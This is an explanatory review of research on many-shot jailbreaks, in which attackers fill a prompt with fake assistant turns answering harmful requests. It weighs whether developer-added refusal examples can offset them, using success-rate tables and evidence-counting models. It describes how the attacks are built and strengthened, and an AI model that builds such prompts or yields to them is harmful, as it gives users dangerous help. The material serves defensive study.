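# Can Developers' Examples of Good Behavior Offset Many-Shot Jailbreaks?

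## How examples in a prompt steer a model, and how attackers use them

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text, called the prompt, and writes what should come next. Besides the user's question, the prompt usually contains other text, such as instructions, documents, earlier parts of the conversation, and examples of the kind of answer wanted. Models pick up patterns from these examples, and attackers can exploit this by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. A model that would normally refuse such requests may then start to answer them. Methods of getting around a model's safety training are called jailbreaks, and researchers call this one a many-shot jailbreak. Developers can add their own examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests, and the question is whether these can cancel the effect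 of the attacker's examples.

A harmless version of the contest could happen on a public library's website, where a chatbot's developer opens every prompt with two examples of the assistant answering a question about opening hours or lost cards in one plain sentence. A visitor then pastes in ten examples of the assistant answering in rhyming couplets, and asks when the children's room closes. All twelve answers appear under the same assistant's name, and the model could reply in either style. A developer who uses example refusals to counter a many-shot jailbreak faces the same situation, except that the attacker's examples show the assistant giving instructions for crimes.

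### Learning without training

In-context learning happens when a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set by training. Each example pairs a request with a reply and is called a demonstration, or shot. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) uses translation as an illustration. After a list of English words paired with their French equivalents, a model will translate the next English word into French without being told to. The effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, so its effects carry over to every later conversation.

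For years a prompt had room for only a handful of demonstrations because context windows were small. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's own account of the attack, says that windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay, and that some models could take a million or more by the spring of 2024. Prompts could then include hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, reports significant gains over using only a few examples on a wide variety of tasks, and any fix for the jailbreak has to preserve those gains.

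### Who controls which part of the prompt

Chat models receive the prompt as a series of messages, each labeled with a role. The system message contains the developer's instructions, user messages contain what the person types, assistant messages contain the model's replies, and tool messages contain the output of programs such as a web search. According to Ackerman and Panickssery, training teaches a model that system text is authoritative, that assistant text is mostly a record of good behavior, and that user or tool text may contain anything, including rude words and harmful requests. OpenAI (2024) listed nearly the same roles, but renamed "system" to "developer" and added a "platform" role for its own messages. The roles are also ranked. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply, and the *Model Spec* (2025) combines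 root-level rules with defaults that users or developers can override.

Attackers can exploit the assistant label because it doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. Anthropic's *Messages examples*, a documentation page for programmers, explains that the company's interface keeps no memory between calls, so the caller sends the whole conversation every time, and the earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. Developers can therefore write demonstrations of good answers and present them as the assistant's own, and attackers can do the same with bad answers. Consumer products such as ChatGPT do not let users insert fake turns, but a user can still type an invented dialogue inside a single message.

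The developer's software assembles the prompt, so the developer normally writes the beginning and can put safe demonstrations there, which are examples of the assistant refusing a harmful request. The attacker fills the middle and can make it very long. The developer can then add text at the end, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* lists mid-conversation system messages among its standard patterns. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, assume a defender in about this position, who can add to the attacker's text but cannot filter or alter it.

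An attacker who is a programmer with direct access to the model may also be the developer who writes the system message. The company that runs the model is then the only defender left, but it can still add text before and after whatever the attacker sends.

### The many-shot jailbreak of 2024

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) named the attack and was the first systematic study of it. Others had already shown that a few harmful demonstrations could weaken a model's refusals, and this study tested the effect of hundreds. The researchers used a model with no safety training to generate harmful question-and-answer pairs, shuffled them, formatted them as a conversation, and put the question they wanted answered at the end. They tried this on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B, all of which are now old models.

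Their plainest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test questions that the model answers instead of refusing. A classifier made the call, and it agreed with human labels 98% of the time on a test set of 2,000 replies. The results for Claude 2.0 on four kinds of harmful request were:

| Harmful demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
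|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A safety test that stopped at four demonstrations would have found almost no effect. The longest of these attacks used nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate had still not levelled off. A million-token context window could hold fourteen attacks of that length.

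How many shots an attacker needs depends a good deal on how strongly the model resists the particular behavior to begin with. The paper's summary, that the attack does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256, fits the requests in the table but oversimplifies the results for some of the others. Attempts to make Claude 2.0 insult people who had asked innocent questions succeeded more than 50% of the time with about 8 demonstrations and more than 90% of the time with 256. On yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy, all five models gave the bad answer nearly every time after about 128 demonstrations.

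The attack also works when the demonstrations don't match the target question, as long as they are varied. Examples drawn from every category of harm except deception still worked on questions about deception, while examples from the discrimination category alone did not. A separate part of the team, using its own code, repeated the attack on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, it succeeded 31% of the time on Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack in the benchmark's published results.

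Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) increased the number of harmful demonstrations from zero to twelve, which raised the attack's success rate from 11% to 47% on GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% on Gemini 3.5. Their attack also perturbs the text of the demonstrations to make them stronger, so those twelve are not directly comparable with twelve of the 2024 kind. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, used up to 128 demonstrations on four models with public weights. Three of them, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, answered more harmful questions as the harmful share of the demonstrations rose. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answered few harmful questions at almost every share. Susceptibility varies with how a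 developer trains the model.

### The power law

Success rates near zero can hide large differences between models. A model that answers one harmful question in ten thousand and a model that answers one in a million will both score 0% on any ordinary test, though the first is much closer to complying. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that reply. Lower values mean the reply is more likely: 0 means certainty, 1 means a probability of about 37%, and 8 means about 1 in 3,000.

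Averaged over many questions, this quantity followed a simple formula:

negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of harmful demonstrations. C sets the starting level, so a large C describes a model that begins far from giving the harmful reply. The exponent α sets how fast added demonstrations wear that resistance down. K is a floor, the value that the curve approaches as n grows without limit. When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

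log(negative log-likelihood) = log C − α·log n

which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. Its height at one shot, log C, is the intercept, and its steepness is the slope, which α measures.

The formula becomes infinite at n = 0, although Anil and colleagues read the intercept as a measure of how safe the model is with no demonstrations. In an appendix, they offer a variant that levels off at both ends and fits the psychopathy questions better at small n. The simple version is good enough for the long attacks that matter here.

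An example with invented numbers shows why the intercept and the slope differ so much for a defender. The harmful reply to a yes-or-no question is a single word, and C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With one demonstration, the negative log-likelihood is 8, so the harmful word has about a 1 in 3,000 chance. To lower the negative log-likelihood to 1, a 37% chance, the attacker needs 64 demonstrations, because 8/√64 = 1.

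If the developer doubles C to 16, the chance of the harmful word with one demonstration drops to about 1 in 9 million, and the model looks almost perfectly safe on any short test. But the attacker needs only √n = 16, or 256 demonstrations, four times as many as before. If the developer instead leaves C at 8 and halves α to 0.25, the attacker needs 8⁴ = 4,096 demonstrations. With α at 0.1, the number passes one billion, more than any context window will hold. Raising K would also work: with K = 3, the chance of the harmful word can never exceed about 5%, however long the attack.

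A higher intercept means an attacker needs more examples, which may be protection enough if the context window is too small to hold them. This protection is fragile, though, because other tricks can lower the intercept again. When Anil and colleagues combined their attack with an unrelated jailbreak, they got more harmful replies at every length they tried. Changing the role labels, for instance to "Question" and "Answer", also moved the intercept while leaving the slope about the same, and if anything it helped the attacker. This weakens the case for the simple precaution of stripping role labels from users' messages.

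The formula predicts the probability of one exact reply. For replies longer than a word, this is far below the probability that the attack succeeds, because a model can comply in many different wordings. In the insult experiments, the average negative log-likelihood of a complete reply stayed around 100 or above, which corresponds to a vanishingly small probability, at shot counts where Claude 2.0 was already insulting people more often than not. A defense therefore needs testing on both the trend in negative log-likelihood, which shows whether and how quickly a model is becoming more likely to comply, and the attack success rate, which shows how often it does.

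### Why the attack is hard to remove

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of power law on harmless tasks. They gave the base model of Claude 2.0, before it was fine-tuned into an assistant, increasing numbers of demonstrations from six ordinary test sets, including trivia, logic puzzles and common-sense questions. Correct answers became more likely as demonstrations were added, following power laws. Ackerman and Panickssery later found the same pattern for harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model.

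The Claude 2.0 study also compared models of different sizes in that family. Larger models tended to have a larger exponent, α, meaning that they learned faster from examples, including harmful ones, and could be jailbroken with fewer of them. Anthropic suggests that this is because larger models are better at in-context learning in general. But on two harmless test sets, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a formula in which size does not affect the exponent, and changes only the level that the curve settles toward, fit the results well.

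Anil and colleagues use a toy model to explain why the attack's success rate follows a power law. They suppose that one component of the network averages a signal over all the demonstrations, and that the rest of the network depends on the demonstrations only through this average. With n demonstrations, the average deviates from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. To a first approximation, deviations in either direction cancel out, leaving an effect that depends on their square and is therefore proportional to 1/n. The chance of a successful attack then approaches its limit as a power law with exponent −1. Nothing in the argument refers to harm, so it would apply equally to a harmless task such as learning French. But it gives every model the same exponent, which is hard to reconcile with exponents that grow with model size, and the researchers left testing it in real networks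 to others.

If a model learns harmful and useful patterns from examples through the same mechanism, a developer cannot disable that mechanism without losing the useful patterns. A model that ignored the examples in its prompt would be immune to the jailbreak, but a library could not use examples to get it to answer in one plain sentence. It would also ignore the developer's demonstrations of safe behavior, which rely on the same ability that the attacker exploits. Shortening the context window would stop the attack too, but people could no longer use long prompts for other work.

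This argument assumes that harmful and harmless learning from examples share a mechanism. The similar shape of their curves suggests this but does not establish it, because curves of the same shape can have different causes. There is also a partial counterexample. Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned one small model in a way that flattened its harmful slope while preserving its ability to learn a harmless task from examples. The 2024 researchers had also tried training against the attack, but changed only the intercept. They had also tried adding refusals or written warnings to the prompt, and the two methods differed greatly in effectiveness.

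### What would count as the defender winning

A defense has to lower the attack success rate at every attack length that fits in the context window. A low success rate against eight harmful demonstrations is weak evidence of a low rate against two hundred, as the table above shows, so tests need to measure whether the rate stays low as the attack grows. How low it must be depends on the harm, and there is no agreed number.

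A defense also has to avoid over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A low attack success rate doesn't rule this out, because a model that refuses everything has a rate of zero. Chen and colleagues test for over-refusal with XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless requests that overcautious models tend to refuse. They also run general tests of mathematics, knowledge and long-document reading to check whether the defense makes the model less capable.

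The remaining condition is that the defense must not add too much expense or delay, or make the answers much worse. The text a developer adds to catch attackers goes into every prompt, although the great majority of users are not attacking anything, and processing it takes money and time. It can also degrade the answers. When Zhang and colleagues added eight harmless examples to prompts that contained no attack, the average score of one mid-sized model, Qwen3-VL-30B, fell from 79.1 to 76.8 on standard tests. A few safe demonstrations may be worth these drawbacks. But if the developer has to match the attacker's examples one for one, the drawbacks grow with the number of examples the attacker uses, and longer context windows make room for more.

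## Two refusals against ten harmful examples

How many example refusals a developer needs to match an attacker depends on how many harmful demonstrations each refusal can offset. Wei, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, proposed protecting a model with example refusals and gave the first figures on this ratio. Their paper came out in October 2023, some months before Anil and colleagues described the many-shot attack, and they revised it in 2024. The two versions of the paper give different numbers for some similar tests, so it matters which one a figure comes from.

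### Building the defense

Wei and colleagues call their method in-context defense. It has three steps. First, the developer collects some harmful requests. The researchers drew theirs at random from AdvBench, a public set of several hundred.

The developer then sends each request, without the attack, to the model they want to protect. A safety-trained model will normally refuse, and the developer keeps its refusal as a demonstration in the model's own words. Developers can also write the refusals by hand. In the paper's example, a user asks for a tutorial on making a bomb, and the assistant apologizes and explains that this would be illegal and dangerous.

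Last, the developer places the demonstrations at the start of the conversation, as if those exchanges had already happened. With k demonstrations, the model receives

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x

where each x with a number is a harmful request, each y is the refusal that followed it, and the final x is whatever the user has sent. The same demonstrations go in front of every user's message, whatever the subject. The developer needs no access to the model's weights and can leave the system message alone, and one or two refusals add little to the running time.

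Wei and colleagues built their attack in the same way, with harmful replies in place of the refusals. They also tried a version in which each reply was only an opening sentence of agreement. Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model from 2023, then wrote the agreeable sentence and stopped, so it was imitating where the replies ended as well as what they said.

### Attacks that contain no demonstrations

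Most of the paper's tests use other kinds of jailbreak. Some of these are transferred attacks, which an attacker develops in one setting and reuses in another without adapting them to the defense. In the 2024 revision, two refusals cut the success rate of one transferred attack on Vicuna from 60% to 4%, but cut that of another only from 59% to 48%. The two attacks were about equally successful against the undefended model, so their success rates there did not predict how much the refusals would help.

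Wei and colleagues' earlier text shows how much each refusal helped against one attack of this type. The researchers used 25 harmful requests to compute a string of characters that made Vicuna comply, then attached the string to other requests. The string worked 90% of the time with no defense, 17% with one refusal and 6% with two. With a reminder in the system message to behave responsibly, it worked 59% of the time.

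A string tuned this finely might fail after any change to the prompt around it. The reminder also changed the prompt but helped much less, which suggests that the refusals did more than disturb the string. Still, harmless demonstrations of the same length would have been a fairer control. The defense also did much worse on Vicuna when the researchers recomputed their attacks with the refusals already in the prompt.

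The refusals had little effect on ordinary work for two of the three models in the earlier text. Wei and colleagues measured this with GLUE, a collection of short language exercises such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The average score fell from 62.0 to 61.1 with one refusal and to 60.2 with two. Falcon-7B, the model that the refusals protected best, accounted for all of the net loss with two refusals, dropping from 59.4 to 53.5. Vicuna lost half a point and Llama 2 gained almost one.

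GLUE scores cannot show whether the defense causes over-refusal, because few GLUE exercises sound like dangerous requests. They are therefore weak evidence for Wei and colleagues' claim that their method avoids the false alarms of filters that screen prompts. MT-Bench, in which another model grades multi-turn conversations, is closer to what people use chatbots for. When Chen and colleagues gave newer models ten safety examples in 2026, the MT-Bench score fell from 7.1 to 6.9 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 9.2 to 9.0 on GPT-4o.

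### The direct contest

The 2024 revision also puts refusals and harmful demonstrations in the same prompt. The refusals come first, the attacker's demonstrations follow, and the harmful question comes last. These are the attack success rates on Vicuna-7B:

| Refusals | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 harmful demonstrations | 10 harmful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| One | 2% | 38% | 59% |
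| Two | 1% | 36% | 56% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first refusal. Against ten harmful demonstrations, it lowers the success rate by 28 points, and the second lowers it by 3 more. The first refusal is weaker in the middle column, where it prevents only about one in six successful jailbreaks, compared with about one in three at ten demonstrations. There is no obvious reason for this, and it may be due to chance in which demonstrations the researchers picked.

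The table also gives a rough estimate of how many harmful demonstrations the refusals offset. With two refusals in place, ten harmful demonstrations succeed 56% of the time. Without refusals, the success rate is 45% at five demonstrations and 87% at ten, and linear interpolation puts 56% at a little over six. The two refusals therefore had about the same effect as removing three or four of the attacker's ten examples. By the same method, the first refusal offset more than three harmful demonstrations and the second less than half of one. Against five harmful demonstrations, the two refusals together offset about one. These figures are approximate because the true curve between the measured points is surely not straight.

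If each refusal offset three harmful demonstrations, a developer could counter an attack of 30 demonstrations with only ten refusals. If later refusals each offset less than half a demonstration, the developer would have to add more than two refusals for every demonstration the attacker adds. The table suggests the second case, but the evidence is a single step from one refusal to two.

Against two refusals, the attack's success rate still climbs from 1% with one harmful demonstration to 36% with five, almost the same rise as with no defense. The refusals do slow the rise between five and ten demonstrations, where the rate climbs another 20 points, about half the undefended rise. But ten demonstrations against two refusals succeed more often than five against none, so an attacker can more than offset the defense by doubling the number of demonstrations.

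Adding refusals in proportion to the harmful demonstrations also doesn't seem to be enough. The attack success rate is 38% with one refusal and five harmful demonstrations, but 56% with two refusals and ten harmful demonstrations. This is only one comparison, and the paper's theorem doesn't help interpret it because the theorem covers prompts with only refusals or only harmful demonstrations.

### How much weight the table can bear

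Refusals were tested against harmful examples only on Vicuna, and the three models in the earlier text differed widely. With ten harmful demonstrations and no defense, the attack succeeded 64% of the time on Vicuna, 5% on Llama 2 and 100% on Falcon, where a single demonstration was enough 97% of the time. On Llama 2, refusals would have had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Vicuna's rate leaves room for a defense to show an effect, but there is little reason to expect refusals to offset harmful examples at the same rate on other models.

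The undefended ten-shot figure for Vicuna is 64% in the earlier text and 87% in the revision. That 23-point gap is not much smaller than the 31-point effect of two refusals, so comparisons within the table are more reliable than its absolute values. The first refusal's effect at ten demonstrations is big enough to take seriously. A different draw of demonstrations could easily produce the second refusal's gains of one to three points, although they go in the same direction in all three columns.

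The method of judging success is a smaller worry. Wei and colleagues searched each reply for phrases typical of refusals, had a language model check whether the reply was harmful, and settled by hand the less than 3% of cases where the two disagreed. The phrase list alone would have been risky, since it includes words as common as "never" and keyword matching can be badly wrong. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report that attacks written in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by keyword matching and 2.7% when judged by a language model.

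The most serious limit is length, because the models could take in only 4,096 tokens. That is room for twelve demonstrations of about 340 tokens each, the average in the longest attacks on Claude 2.0. Ten harmful demonstrations was therefore close to the maximum, and on Claude 2.0 an attack that short hardly worked for most kinds of request. The contest shows what happens with very few demonstrations on a model with weak defenses.

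The refusals also always come first. As the attacker adds demonstrations, the refusals become a smaller share of the prompt and move further from the question. The table cannot separate these two effects, and refusals might work better in another position.

### More refusals, newer models

Chen and colleagues come closest to a longer rerun. They set 32 harmful demonstrations against different defenses on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions from HarmBench and AdvBench:

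| Defense | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| One refusal at the start | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Ten safety examples | 55.0% | 65.0% |

Going from one example to ten lowered the success rate by only three or four points. The comparison is imperfect because the two rows come from separate experiments and the examples may differ in more than number. Still, the result is consistent with the Vicuna contest, where extra refusals also added little, and here even the first refusal did little. The ten examples also made little difference on larger models, where the attack was already weak. On HarmBench, the success rate fell from 10.2% to 9.7% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 9.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

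*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers a related problem. Google tried to use examples to teach Gemini to ignore malicious instructions hidden in retrieved emails. The number of examples did not correlate strongly with the fall in attack success, but their position in the prompt made a large difference.

*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which shares authors with the original paper, reports a more encouraging result. The study varied the number of refusals on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each refusal example showed a harmful request already wrapped in the jailbreak being tested, followed by the assistant declining. Four of these examples brought the average attack success rate below 10%.

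General-purpose refusals did far worse on one of the same jailbreaks, lowering the average success rate only from 53.4% to 40.6%. On Qwen, one of the three models, the rate rose from 42.9% to 48.0%. Refusals matched to a different jailbreak did no better, leaving the average at 42.5%. To use matched refusals in practice, Chen, Wei and colleagues store tens of thousands of examples and use a search model to pick the few that most resemble each incoming message. A developer must have seen an attack before adding refusals for it.

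None of those attacks used harmful demonstrations, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the many-shot case. But it raises the possibility that Wei and colleagues' refusals were weak partly because they showed the assistant declining plain requests. To match a many-shot jailbreak, an example would have to show a refusal after a run of harmful demonstrations, which would take up far more of the prompt.

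Refusals can also interfere with a developer's other instructions. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three refusals to two kinds of system message and tried six jailbreaks, none of them many-shot. The first message described the model as a safe assistant, and the second described its task as giving safe answers. On Qwen-7B-Chat, the refusals cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 5.4% to 0.9% with the first message but raised it from 3.5% to 17.1% with the second.

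Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce an identity but distract from a task. They predict that more refusals would strengthen both effects, but they tested only three. Their explanation fails for Qwen3-8B when it reasons at length before answering. There, the refusals made the model less safe with either message, and with the "safe assistant" message the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 22.4%.

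## What evidence-counting models predict

Wei and colleagues tested good examples against at most ten harmful ones, but an attacker with a long context window can use hundreds. Predicting what happens at that scale requires a theory of how much each added example changes the model's behavior. The most developed theories treat examples as evidence. In the simplest of them, a defender has to match the attacker's harmful examples with good ones almost one for one.

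### Two possible assistants

A language model trains on documents that mostly stay consistent from beginning to end. A letter that starts out rude, for example, usually stays rude. A model can therefore predict the next words better if it infers what kind of document it is continuing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that in-context learning comes from this inference. They trained small models on artificial text with the same long-range consistency, and the models learned from examples in a prompt without being trained to.

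Bayesian inference is a rule for revising the odds between rival explanations. When new evidence arrives, you multiply the odds by how much more likely that evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Calling a model's Bayesian inference "implicit" means only that its predictions shift roughly as this rule would shift them, whatever happens inside the network.

In a many-shot jailbreak, the rival explanations are two kinds of assistant that could have produced the transcript so far. One helps with harmful requests and the other refuses them. Wei and colleagues write the model as a mixture of the two:

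P = λ·P_harmful + (1 − λ)·P_safe

P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, and P_harmful and P_safe are the probabilities the harmful and safe assistants would assign to it. The weight λ is the harmful assistant's share before the prompt contains any examples. Safety training lowers λ, but Wei and colleagues doubt that it can reach zero, because the training text contains toxic material.

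They then make three strong assumptions. Both assistants are equally likely to receive any given request, so only the replies count as evidence. Each assistant answers a request the same way whatever came before it, so a run of refusals does not make the harmful assistant more cautious. Finally, each assistant is more than e^Δ times as likely as the other to give its own typical reply to a harmful request (about 2.7 times when Δ = 1).

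It follows that every harmful demonstration multiplies the odds of the harmful assistant by more than e^Δ, and every refusal divides them by more than e^Δ. Wei and colleagues score the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1 and ask how many demonstrations bring the model's average score within ε of one assistant's. These numbers are enough:

harmful demonstrations: k ≥ (1/Δ)·[ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)]

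safe demonstrations: k ≥ (1/Δ)·[ln 2 + ln(1/(1−λ)) + ln(1/ε)]

Suppose λ = 0.01, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The first sum is 0.69 + 4.61 + 2.30 = 7.6, so 8 harmful demonstrations are enough. In the second sum, the middle term is only 0.01 and the total is just over 3, so 4 safe demonstrations are enough.

Comparing the two bounds is misleading, although Wei and colleagues take the gap between them as a reason why their defense needed only one or two refusals while their attack needed many more examples. A model with λ = 0.01 is already within 0.01 of the safe assistant without any refusals, so it meets the target of 0.1. The proof arrives at 4 because one step replaces λ with 1. More importantly, the second bound applies to a prompt that contains no attack, so there is almost no harmful behavior for refusals to reduce.

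### Both kinds of example in one prompt

Extending the theorem to a prompt with both kinds of example takes one more assumption, which is not in the paper: each example must shift the odds by exactly e^Δ, and not just by more than that. Without it, a few very persuasive harmful examples could outweigh any number of ordinary refusals. With it, the factors multiply and partly cancel:

odds of harm ≈ [λ/(1−λ)]·exp(Δ·(k_harmful − k_safe))

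Only the difference between the two counts matters. With λ = 0.01, the odds start at 1 to 99. They become even when Δ·(k_harmful − k_safe) = ln 99, which is about 4.6. With Δ = 1, an attacker needs about five more examples than the defender, however many the defender has used. Against 205 harmful demonstrations, the longest attack on Claude 2.0, the defender needs about 200 refusals to keep the odds even.

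A 50% chance of harm would be a poor result for the defender. Keeping the chance at 10% takes about 203 refusals, and keeping it at the original 1% takes all 205. An attacker can also raise it from 10% to 90% with only between four and five extra examples, whether the prompt holds ten examples or a thousand.

If each refusal were stronger, the defender would need fewer of them. For example, if each refusal shifted the odds three times as far on the log scale as a harmful example, about 67 refusals would bring 205 harmful examples to even odds. But if the attacker doubled the number of harmful examples, the defender would still need roughly twice as many refusals.

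Safety training helps surprisingly little in this model. Cutting λ a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, obliges the attacker to add only about 4.6 more examples, because λ enters through its logarithm. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, looked for this pattern in trained models. They derived a formula for the probability of the next example after n examples of the same behavior:

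p = [ρ₊·P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊·P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn)]

Here ρ₊ is the starting weight of the demonstrated behavior, like λ above, and ρ₋ is the starting weight of the alternative. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the two behaviors assign to a typical example, and K measures how much the model learns from each example. After n examples, the odds of the demonstrated behavior over the alternative are (ρ₊/ρ₋)·(P₊/P₋)^(Kn), which is simple counting again, with Δ = K·ln(P₊/P₋).

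Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small models trained on text from five artificial sources. They fine-tuned each model to favor one source, then put examples from the others in the prompt. Light fine-tuning changed how much weight the model initially gave each source but left its knowledge of the disfavored sources largely intact, so enough examples brought the suppressed behavior back. Heavier fine-tuning reduced that knowledge, but larger models needed more fine-tuning to get the same effect.

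They found much the same in Llama-3.1-8B when they compared the base model with the instruction-tuned version. The tuned model started with lower weights on harmful behaviors, but with enough examples the weights still rose to their ceiling. On this evidence, instruction tuning delays a many-shot jailbreak but doesn't prevent it.

The formula's good fit does not prove that models are Bayesian, because a simple S-shaped curve with no Bayesian reasoning behind it fits about as well. Across seven instruction-trained models, the average error was 0.163 for the formula, 0.160 for the S-shaped curve and 0.168 for the power law. The formula did better on the small models when it had to predict the rest of a curve from the first 5% of its points. Arora and colleagues claim only that Bayesian learning is compatible with their results.

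### Evidence that grows more slowly

Simple counting gives the hundredth harmful example as much force as the first, so it predicts that every example raises the log-odds of success by the same amount. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, equal to 0 at even odds and −4.6 at a 1% success rate. Wei and colleagues' success rates for Vicuna, converted to log-odds, contradict this prediction.

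With no demonstrations in the prompt, Vicuna answered 1% of the harmful questions. The first harmful demonstration raised the log-odds of an answer by 2.2. The next four added about 0.56 each, the five after those about 0.42 each, and the last five about 0.04 each. Those last five raised the success rate only from 87% to 89%. If Vicuna refuses a few questions under any circumstances, that could explain why the last demonstrations added so little, but not why the second through fifth added so much less than the first.

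Claude 2.0 shows the same pattern over a much longer range. In Anil and colleagues' results for deceptive requests, the log-odds rose by 1.3 from 16 to 32 demonstrations, by 0.9 from 32 to 64, and by 0.6 from 64 to 128. Simple counting predicts that each increase should be twice the previous one.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build diminishing returns into the count. They borrow the power law from the many-shot study and use its exponent to discount the evidence, so that N examples of one behavior give

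log-odds = b + γ·N^(1−α)

where b is the log-odds with no examples and γ sets the strength of the evidence. With α = 0, this is simple counting. With α = 0.5, evidence grows as the square root of N, and an attacker needs four times as many examples to double it.

In the new formula, a smaller value of the borrowed exponent α makes evidence accumulate faster, whereas in the power law it described a model that learned more slowly from harmful examples. It is therefore safer to treat α here as a number fitted to the data than as something the power law explains.

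Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about attitudes such as psychopathy and narcissism, with up to 128 examples in the prompt. They also used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity toward or away from a behavior. In the formula, steering changes only the starting point. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities on held-out data was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and almost the same for three other models. But the held-out data came from different steering strengths, so the test did not show whether the formula can predict behavior on longer prompts from behavior on shorter ones.

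A square root also fits most of the Vicuna figures. With b = −4.6, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the formula gives success rates of 7%, 47% and 85% at one, five and ten demonstrations, and Wei and colleagues measured 8%, 45% and 87%. At fifteen it gives 96%, which is too high. The formula fits GPT-4 badly with any γ, because GPT-4's success rate was still 1% with five demonstrations and rose to 46% with ten.

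### What slower growth does for the defender

To predict a contest, the square-root model needs a rule for combining the two sides. One possibility is to count each side separately, so that the attacker's evidence is the square root of the number of harmful examples and the defender's is the square root of the number of refusals. With a starting chance of 1% and γ = 1, the odds are even when

√k_harmful − √k_safe = 4.6

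For 205 harmful examples, √205 is 14.3, which leaves 9.7 for the defender to offset. That takes 9.7 squared, or about 95, refusals, compared with 200 under simple counting.

Most of this saving comes from counting the attacker's and defender's examples separately. The attacker's 205th example adds only 0.035 to the log-odds because the attacker's curve is nearly flat by then, while the defender's first refusal subtracts 1 because the defender's curve is steep at the start. This assumes that the attacker's examples don't make the model any less responsive to the defender's. That may be true of real models, but it doesn't follow from the square root.

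Bigelow and colleagues' own derivation points to a different rule. Their appendix handles mixed examples by taking the difference between the two counts and discounting it according to the total number of examples in the prompt:

log-odds = b + γ·(k_harmful − k_safe)/(k_harmful + k_safe)^α

Under this rule, a long attack weakens every example, including the first refusal. Offsetting the same 205 harmful examples then takes about 122 refusals. Bigelow and colleagues did not test the formula on prompts that mixed harmful examples with refusals.

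Growth could also be slower than a square root. Dai and Patel analyzed prompts that mixed harmful demonstrations with benign ones, and modeled the log-odds as depending on the logarithm of each count, with a separate coefficient for each side. The last row of the table below applies that form to refusals, with equal strength on both sides. All four rows assume the same undefended model, which starts with a 1% chance of harm and reaches even odds after about 21 harmful examples. Each entry is the number of refusals needed to bring the attack back to even odds.

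| How evidence grows | 64 harmful examples | 205 harmful examples | 1,000 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the count | 43 | 184 | 979 |
| Square root, discounted by the total | 22 | 122 | 805 |
| Square root, each side separately | 12 | 95 | 730 |
| Logarithm, each side separately | 2 | 8 | 44 |

The first row gives 184 rather than 200 for the middle attack because matching the other rows requires weaker examples, which lower Δ to about 0.22.

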